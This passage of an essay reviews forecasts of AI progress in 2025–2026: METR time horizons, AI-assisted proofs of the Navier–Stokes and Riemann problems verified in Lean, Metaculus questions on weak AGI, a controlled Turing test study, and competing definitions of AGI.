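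The superforecasters did somewhat better with 2028, although they had expected slower progress than the experts in the 2022 tournament. They may have learned from that experience.

Cotra made the same kind of error, though a smaller one. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she was working at METR and, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A horizon of one working week in November would be near her 80th percentile, which is not a large error for a forecast.

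Other forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments in early 2025 that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. A reply to tdo's note on GPT-5 pointed out that one curve from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The measured 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. People who expected sudden acceleration in 2025 were also wrong, and most forecasters would have done better to extend METR's trend without adjusting it.

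### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's chart became famous well beyond AI evaluators. People who share it often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. That claim goes far beyond what METR measured. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, and such tasks are the easiest for developers to train models on by trial and error. The models may therefore have improved more on METR's tasks than on work whose quality is hard to check.

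METR largely agrees, and describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic measure of success. In the original study, AI systems did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that they scored substantially lower when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did the scoring. In its defence, METR says it found similar exponential growth in several other fields, although the horizons there started at different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

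The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are relevant to automating AI research because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth doing.

Critics also object that the people METR times know too little about the job. An engineer who has worked on a program for years can fix in ten minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long a professional would need for the same work in an ordinary job, but replies that the comparison is fair because the AI system starts with just as little background. That seems a good answer if the question is how difficult the tasks are, but it doesn't help an employer judge whether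 AI can replace the experienced engineer.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam estimated their 80% horizons from Epoch AI's index of capabilities. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam's method gives 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

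These ratios depend on an indirect estimate, and 26.7 hours may well be too high. It is nearly four times the 7 hours that GPT-5's curve suggests for GPT-6 Astra. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, neither a person nor a machine would have an 80% horizon. Still, only a very large error would remove a gap of this size.

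The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. If the time horizon for work inside companies were always 33 times shorter than the horizon on METR's tasks, it would lag by about five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days per doubling. Forecasters could then keep using METR's trend and add the delay. Naam argues that they can't, because the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR's results from other fields suggest growth rates similar to its main trend, but they also come largely from benchmarks. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence against those results, though it is more direct evidence about ordinary work.

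## Forecasts of when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem

METR can time people only on tasks that people can finish. A famous unsolved problem has no human time or score, because every mathematician who has tried it has failed. An AI system that solves one has done something no person had done, whichever people we compare it with. Several of the forecasts are hard to score because mathematicians worked with the AI systems that settled two such problems in 2026, even though the appearance of a correct proof seems like a clear event to predict.

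The best-known list of famous mathematical problems is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases can break down, and P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The others are the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a problem about Yang–Mills theory in physics, and the Poincaré conjecture, the only one solved before 2026. Grigori Perelman, who proved it, declined the money because the institute had not honoured Richard Hamilton's earlier work, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*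 (2026).

### The forecasts

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | AI can solve a long-standing open problem | 50% chance only after 2047 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis solved | December 2059 |
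| Metaculus users | June 2026 | AI "operating independently" solves a Millennium problem | December 2035 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2040s |
| Metaculus users | Mid-November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2035 |

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem after it reached HLMI, which they forecast for 2047. The LEAP panel was more optimistic but divided. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. The median estimate of the chance by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

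Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The problems were about a hundred years old on average and mathematicians had solved only one, which suggested a low number. But some things that people find very hard are easy for machines, so Mayland tried not to treat the problems' difficulty for people as a measure of their difficulty for AI. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem.

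The 2059 Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis appeared among the related questions on the page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the two later forecasts. If all three forecasts are for the same question, users moved the date about 25 years earlier in a single year.

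### Two problems in eleven weeks

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system proved that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the equations break down. The Clay institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system established the two that amount to a disproof. In its proof, a smooth outside force drives the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to produce a proof that needs no such force, as Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

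The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the first proof came from an effort OpenAI began on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI set a new model to work on all six that remained. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said they "didn't expect it to solve any."

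On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, a model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of functions that describe primes in arithmetic progressions (sequences that increase by a fixed amount, such as 3, 7, 11, 15).

The proof adapts an argument that mathematicians had already used to prove an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems. One method, due to Stepanov, uses polynomials that vanish repeatedly at the same point, as (x − 1)³ does at x = 1. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate the repetition with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over the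 primes up to X, the chain is about √X long.

### What the proof checker established

Alpöge published the proof, without a paper, as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether anyone understands it.

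Someone still has to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the announcement, describes how the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library did this. The library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined long before there was a proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so it is very unlikely that it passed because of a bug in Lean.

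A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that a written proof of the same theorem is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One written estimate requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five. The Lean check therefore doesn't establish that the written proof is sound, though the researchers don't claim that it is wrong.

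Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version that could be wrong, but this also makes it almost impossible to read. Claude's attempt to put it into prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes Alpöge calling the result an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". The argument also draws on a large part of modern number theory, and few people know all of it. As of 22 November, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end, according to Maier, and Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it.

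People may soon be able to read the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six checkers accepted the shorter proof. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen intermediate statements in more familiar mathematics, but doesn't yet prove all of those statements in full.

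### How the wording decides the result

By the account in Alpöge's note, he chose the direction and Claude did most of the work that followed. He had seen a way to combine two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He wrote that Claude then supplied dozens of surprising ideas, including the chain of theta lifts, and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

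Lean can't check who had which idea. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the result a day after its shares began trading, though he denies that this influenced the timing. Other reporting also gives him a substantial role. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

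The Riemann proof therefore almost certainly fails the independence condition in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The Navier–Stokes proof is a closer case. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents "autonomous" but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. These mathematicians did not contribute as experts in the subject, according to Daily Baltic, but they carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, which the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts describes as "cross-pollinating" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). Choosing which ideas to pass on could itself be a mathematical contribution. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it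 may stay open for some time even if Metaculus accepts that the agents worked independently.

LEAP's "substantially assist" criterion is easier to satisfy. Five specialists would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Riemann proof should meet it, since nobody seems to have been close to one without AI. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft was released on 20 November, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

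The Navier–Stokes proof might not pass this test as easily, although people contributed less to it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledges in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that recent breakthroughs had raised hopes of a solution. A specialist might think that mathematicians would soon have found one anyway. The best reply is that Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI, so their progress is little evidence of what people could have done without it. The proof's originality is also disputed. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's unpublished work, but can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

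LEAP's forecasts also depend on when the Clay institute recognizes a solution. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Neither proof can meet these conditions by the end of 2027. Mayland forecast 2% because he had noticed the two-year rule. If the institute keeps to it, he will get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004 for 2027, even though an AI system solved a Millennium problem in 2026.

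Read strictly, the same rule means that the experts' 20% for 2030 was at most the chance that someone would publish a solution by the end of 2028. Mayland thought the rules might explain why the panel's median was so low. The question could still resolve negatively. The Clay Mathematics Institute took about seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, says that reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof will be arduous. OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize need not prevent recognition, since Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, also refused it.

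Meeting the AI Impacts milestone doesn't depend on a prize committee's decision. The Navier–Stokes proof was arguably feasible by September 2025 under the survey's definition of "feasible", which allows a laboratory up to a year. About two years earlier, respondents had put the milestone more than 23 years away. Someone who insists on complete independence could also object here, but only on the basis of what OpenAI's staff did during those 88 hours.

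isinlor's question, which had drawn 230 forecasters and stood at 38% in November 2025, also turns on OpenAI's proof if Navier–Stokes counts as the next problem solved. By any ordinary use of "solved by AI" the answer should be yes, and 38% was then a better forecast than most of the others.

### How surprised forecasters really were

By the week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Metaculus users had revised their forecast date to 2035, which was still about nine years too late. This overstates how wrong active forecasters were because, as Mowshowitz points out, many users enter a prediction and don't return to update it. He thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

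The other questions also seem neglected. By November 2025, only 21 people had forecast when the individual problems would be solved. On the question about an AI working independently, the median forecast was June 2035 in November 2025. By June 2026 it had moved later, to December 2035, while AI systems were getting much better at mathematics. That question had only 17 forecasters by then, so one or two people could have caused the change.

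Statements by people following the subject closely are better evidence of surprise. Brown knew far more about OpenAI's new model than anyone on Metaculus, but he had not expected it to solve any of the six problems. In October, OpenAI published a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, called it the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years" and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Someone who expected a proof within weeks would be very unlikely to have mentioned 2050, although a proof in 2026 is consistent with his prediction.

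Claude also forecast badly. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being resolved within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Metaculus's outdated date implied an even chance of a proof within nine years. If the daily chance were constant, the chance within 40 days would be about 0.8%, higher than the 0.5% Claude had treated as the limit. Claude later recognized that its main mistake was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

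Hassabis's forecast was the closest. A year and a half from the beginning of 2025 is the middle of 2026, a couple of months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, though a rival company reached the result first. Company leaders make many optimistic predictions, so one success doesn't show that their forecasts are generally good, but the LEAP panel had access to a nearly correct date and mostly gave it little weight.

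### A general warning or a special case

In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the Riemann proof as a warning about AI in general. He argues that for thirty years people had named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. With earlier results, one could suspect that AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

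Naming the problem in advance makes the evidence stronger, because nobody could have chosen it after seeing which problems AI had solved. But OpenAI had its model work on all six remaining problems in September, focused its resources on Navier–Stokes after hearing that other mathematicians were exploring similar research, and then announced a solution to that problem alone. Success on Navier–Stokes was therefore a poor guide to when AI would solve the other five.

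The opposing view is that mathematics is unusually well suited to current training methods. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a signal when one succeeds. The Straits Times notes that this is hard in creative writing, philosophy or ethics, where people disagree about which answers are right. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof without human help, so a model can practise as often as its developer can afford.

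Yudkowsky's argument also depends on testing, so the two views differ more about how much important work can be tested this way than about how the models improved. Only part of AI research can be tested this way. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher, but research also needs the kind of judgement that models did badly on in METR's November tasks. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can outdo people on very hard problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about work that needs other kinds of judgement.

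De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In one respect the comparison makes the recent results seem too narrow, because Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, whereas models like Claude also write software and prose. But a general-purpose model can still be much better at mathematics than at its other tasks.

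### Prediction markets after the proof

The clearest change in forecasts after 20 November was in a betting market on P versus NP. The price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, according to Patrick McKenzie, quoted by Mowshowitz. This multiplies the odds by at least 19, a very large change to base on the solution of a different problem.

Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks the price should have been above 5% beforehand and has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He objects mainly to the prices for other dates. On 25 November the market gave a 16% chance of a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of the year, which he thinks is too high. He thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

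The prices also don't fit a constant chance of a solution. A 16% chance in every 37-day period would add up to about 85% by the end of 2027, but the market's price for that date was just over 50%. Traders apparently thought a solution was especially likely in the next few weeks. They may have heard rumours that someone already had a solution, like those before the Navier–Stokes announcement, or simply expected the run of famous proofs to continue.

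## The Turing test and general human-level intelligence

A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to do an ordinary office job, so forecasts of human-level AI in general need a broader standard. Since January 2020, Metaculus users have been forecasting when AI will meet one such standard. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass four older tests that compare machines with people. Metaculus describes these tests as easy for a typical college-educated person.

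The system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in a typed conversation. It must score at least 90% on Winograd questions, which require working out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The system must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, working from images of the exam pages. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

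Between early 2020 and 2023, the Metaculus community's forecast date for human-like AI moved about 25 years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Since then, the date has mostly moved later.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | 25% and 75% points | Median for "general AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | | |
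| 2023 | January 2026 | | |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 and 2029 | |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | November 2025 and December 2029 | |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 and May 2030 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 and March 2032 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 and November 2029 | November 2030 |

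In February 2025 the Metaculus median was still 2026, but by June 2026 it had moved to the middle of 2028, even though AI systems had reached Olympiad gold in the meantime and improved their scores on nearly every test. The median probably moved because forecasters kept expecting the question to resolve soon and it stayed open. In June 2025 Metaculus users saw a one in four chance of a qualifying system by 20 November, and in September they saw the same chance by 10 January 2026, but no system had qualified by either date. Forecasters don't seem to have concluded that AI was slowing down, because their date for the harder question about "general AI" hardly changed between October 2025 and June 2026.

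### What keeps the question open

The SAT and pronoun conditions are now easy for language models. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 against their definition of AGI in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. The best models also correctly answer almost all of the easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam*, so they are unlikely to have much trouble with pronouns. But the SAT condition may be impossible to certify, because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. This was a sensible precaution against memorisation in 2020, but a developer that trains its models on much of the public web could hardly show that it had complied.

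Montezuma's Revenge requires a model to watch a screen and react quickly. GPT-5 got only three points out of ten for speed in the same tests, partly because it processed images slowly. In a play-money market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it, citing this game and the rule that a single system must do everything. Newer models may well manage the game, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzles and games of ARC-AGI-3. But someone would still have to run the test, and a company gains little from mastering an old Atari game.

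*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. Metaculus' administrators also interpreted this condition strictly. Judges in past Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, so the administrators decided that casual conversation with an unsuspecting judge isn't enough. The contest was last held in 2019, shortly before the Metaculus question opened. The date forecast on Metaculus therefore partly reflects when forecasters expect somebody to organise the right tests.

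The question about "general AI" sets a higher standard. According to Longterm Wiki, its conditions include general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which judges are instructed to unmask the machine. Metaculus users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. That would be January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. Far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, and medians from different groups don't have to be consistent. Still, some forecasters apparently expect AI to become far more intelligent than people before it can meet every condition for general AI.

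### A controlled Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should converse in writing with a person and a machine and then decide which was which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, followed this design with two groups, students at UC San Diego and people recruited online. Each judge spent five minutes messaging a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose the one they thought was human. The researchers assigned systems to judges at random and published their analysis plan in advance.

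Some of the models received a "persona" prompt with instructions to adopt a particular human character and writing style. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, served as a baseline.

| System | Share of conversations in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
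| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

A machine that imitated people perfectly would score 50%, because judges could only guess. LLaMa's 56% was not statistically different from that. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, so it must have matched their idea of a human better than the humans did. They also mistook ELIZA, which had no understanding of the conversation, for a person nearly a quarter of the time, which is a reason for caution about their judgments.

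GPT-4.5 failed without the persona prompt, which is the most obvious objection to the result. Benjamin Bergen accepts that the models may have been better at appearing human than at working out what that would require. But a model without such instructions has no particular reason to hide what it is, and a human actor would also need to know the part. Whether the result counts depends on whether the test is for what a system can do or what it does unprompted, and Turing's proposal doesn't settle this.

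The choice of judges is a more serious problem than the length of the conversations. Models also passed as human in a replication with 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, which reports the study's publication in a scientific journal in 2026. The students did slightly better as judges than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about life on campus. Judges with experience of language models might do better still, and a strict reading of the Metaculus condition requires such judges.

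Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. GPT-4.5 won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and a model that solved a hard mathematical problem in seconds would be recognized as a machine. Bergen doubts that Turing had such traits in mind, though an imagined exchange in Turing's paper does include a slow and incorrect answer to an addition problem. Imitating a person was a demanding test of ability when machines were much worse than people at most things, but a machine that is better than people at many things has to hide some of its ability in order to pass.

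### The case that AI is already there

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is a different person from the Bergen of the Turing test study.) They start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and then remove requirements that no individual person meets, such as knowing everything or being good at every task. They still require breadth across subjects like mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence within each.

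Erika Johnson's account of the article for the University of California describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, and the middle level includes Olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached both. The highest level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because very few people achieve it. Since the article appeared, AI systems have arguably reached that level too, at least in mathematics.

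The article's best argument is that we should judge machines and people by the same standard. We credit strangers with general intelligence after hearing them talk and seeing them solve problems, without looking inside their heads. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the article maintains that there is much stronger evidence of this kind for language models than we ask of any individual person. Critics who want still more evidence from a machine therefore have to explain why they hold it to a higher standard.

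The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives such an explanation in the discussion on Daily Nous. In principle, a machine could look up its replies in an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. It would behave intelligently without being intelligent. We trust other people's behaviour as evidence of intelligence partly because we know their brains work much like ours, and we don't know this about language models. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise objects to the article's functionalism, the theory of mind that treats intelligent behaviour as enough for intelligence.

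Maudlin's argument seems sound, but it matters more for the nature of intelligence than for forecasts of AI. If the table could write software or discover drugs, it would affect the world as much as a machine that understood what it was doing. Another reader, Daniel Story, found a problem more relevant to forecasting. The article defines AGI by the tasks people can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, it dismisses the requirement as a bias towards humans. Its standard is therefore less demanding than its opening definition suggests.

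The reply with the most evidence is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They argue that success on tests is weak evidence that a system will cope with unfamiliar situations. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. The ratings alone would not have revealed this difference, which matters when a case is uncertain.

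In this reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's mathematical results as recombinations of existing techniques that solved isolated and sometimes obscure problems. That was a fair description of many results at the time, but it doesn't fit the later Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Their point about reliability has held up better, since none of the models that Hong tested in 2026 met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

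### Scoring ten abilities separately

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote that reply, had also joined Hendrycks and colleagues in trying to make the standard precise. Their paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Most modern intelligence tests follow its categories. An AI can score up to ten points on each of ten broad abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI.

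| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero for storing memories means neither model could keep learning from its own experience. Developers work around this by giving a model a long record of earlier work to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" because they make a system look more capable than it is. They expect this one to fail on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

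The best argument for this approach is that the list of abilities already existed, so nobody can drop one, such as memory, because machines are bad at it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for that reason. It also points out that the researchers still had to choose how to adapt the tests and weight the scores, and that they don't state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. The persona prompt raised the same question in the Turing test.

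Fares Fourati objects to adding the scores up. A total lets a strength compensate for a weakness, so a system could score 90 with no long-term memory at all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

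where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities as percentages. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities pull the result down more, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any score is. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 drops from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

These figures depend on arbitrary choices too. A score of zero would make M(p) zero whenever p is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number. This is the only reason GPT-5 gets 16% at p = 0. With a true zero its final score would be about 22%. The range of p matters much more, and there is no obvious reason to stop at −1. Fourati supports the result by comparing it with GPT-5's 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But Metaculus users now expect a best score of 96.5% on that test before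 2027, and it would be surprising if AI had become equally strong in all ten abilities.

A deeper problem is that the ten categories describe how abilities vary among people. Someone with a good memory for stories usually has a reasonable memory for other things, so evaluators can learn about a broad ability from a short test. They may learn much less by giving the same test to a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues try to allow for this by specifying many narrow tasks within each ability and letting evaluators use the best tests available at the time.

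### Unevenness and narrower thresholds

Others doubt that any single threshold can work while AI abilities are so uneven. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd applies the percentile levels of Morris and colleagues. He finds current systems superhuman at recalling information and expert at some other tasks, but still below "competent AGI", which requires reaching the 50th percentile across a wide range of tasks. Duraisamy (2026), an engineer, accepts the *Nature* article's conclusion but calls the result "jagged" general intelligence. People can therefore agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI.

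The strongest argument for this view is that by the time a machine matches people at its weakest skill, it will already be far ahead of them at many others, as AI Impacts pointed out in 2014. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point when they list several kinds of AI that could matter before or after AGI, including one that could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and another that could carry out AI research without human help.

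A system's weakest ability can limit how useful it is. An assistant that does everything well except remember last week's instructions still needs a supervisor, and paying the supervisor may be most of the cost. Passing a general threshold would matter because it would remove the last of these weaknesses. People's abilities are uneven too, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, and we still find it useful to ask whether someone is competent to do a job.

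Some forecasters have therefore chosen a narrower threshold. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", defined as an AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if it had to dismiss its human software engineers to do so. This threshold still compares AI with people, but it depends on which of the two the company would give up, so nobody has to decide whether their abilities match. The group had estimated the date from METR's time horizons, but now considers it unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to such a system.

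### Economic effects as the standard

A test based on what an employer would give up is close to one based on AI's effect on the economy. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used an economic test when they treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Workers and governments care about jobs, prices and growth, and they can observe these without agreeing on what intelligence is. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans.

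Hendrycks and colleagues reply that profit is a poor sign of general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Economic effects also depend on prices, laws and how quickly firms adopt new tools, so they may come too late to serve as a warning. Different economic measures can also give conflicting results. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. There was still no large effect on GDP or employment.

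Forecasters don't expect AGI and transformative AI to coincide either. The Metaculus median for world economic growth five years after AGI, based on only 35 people's answers, is 7.4% a year, far below the 20 to 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2030 may therefore expect much less change by 2035 than others associate with the term.

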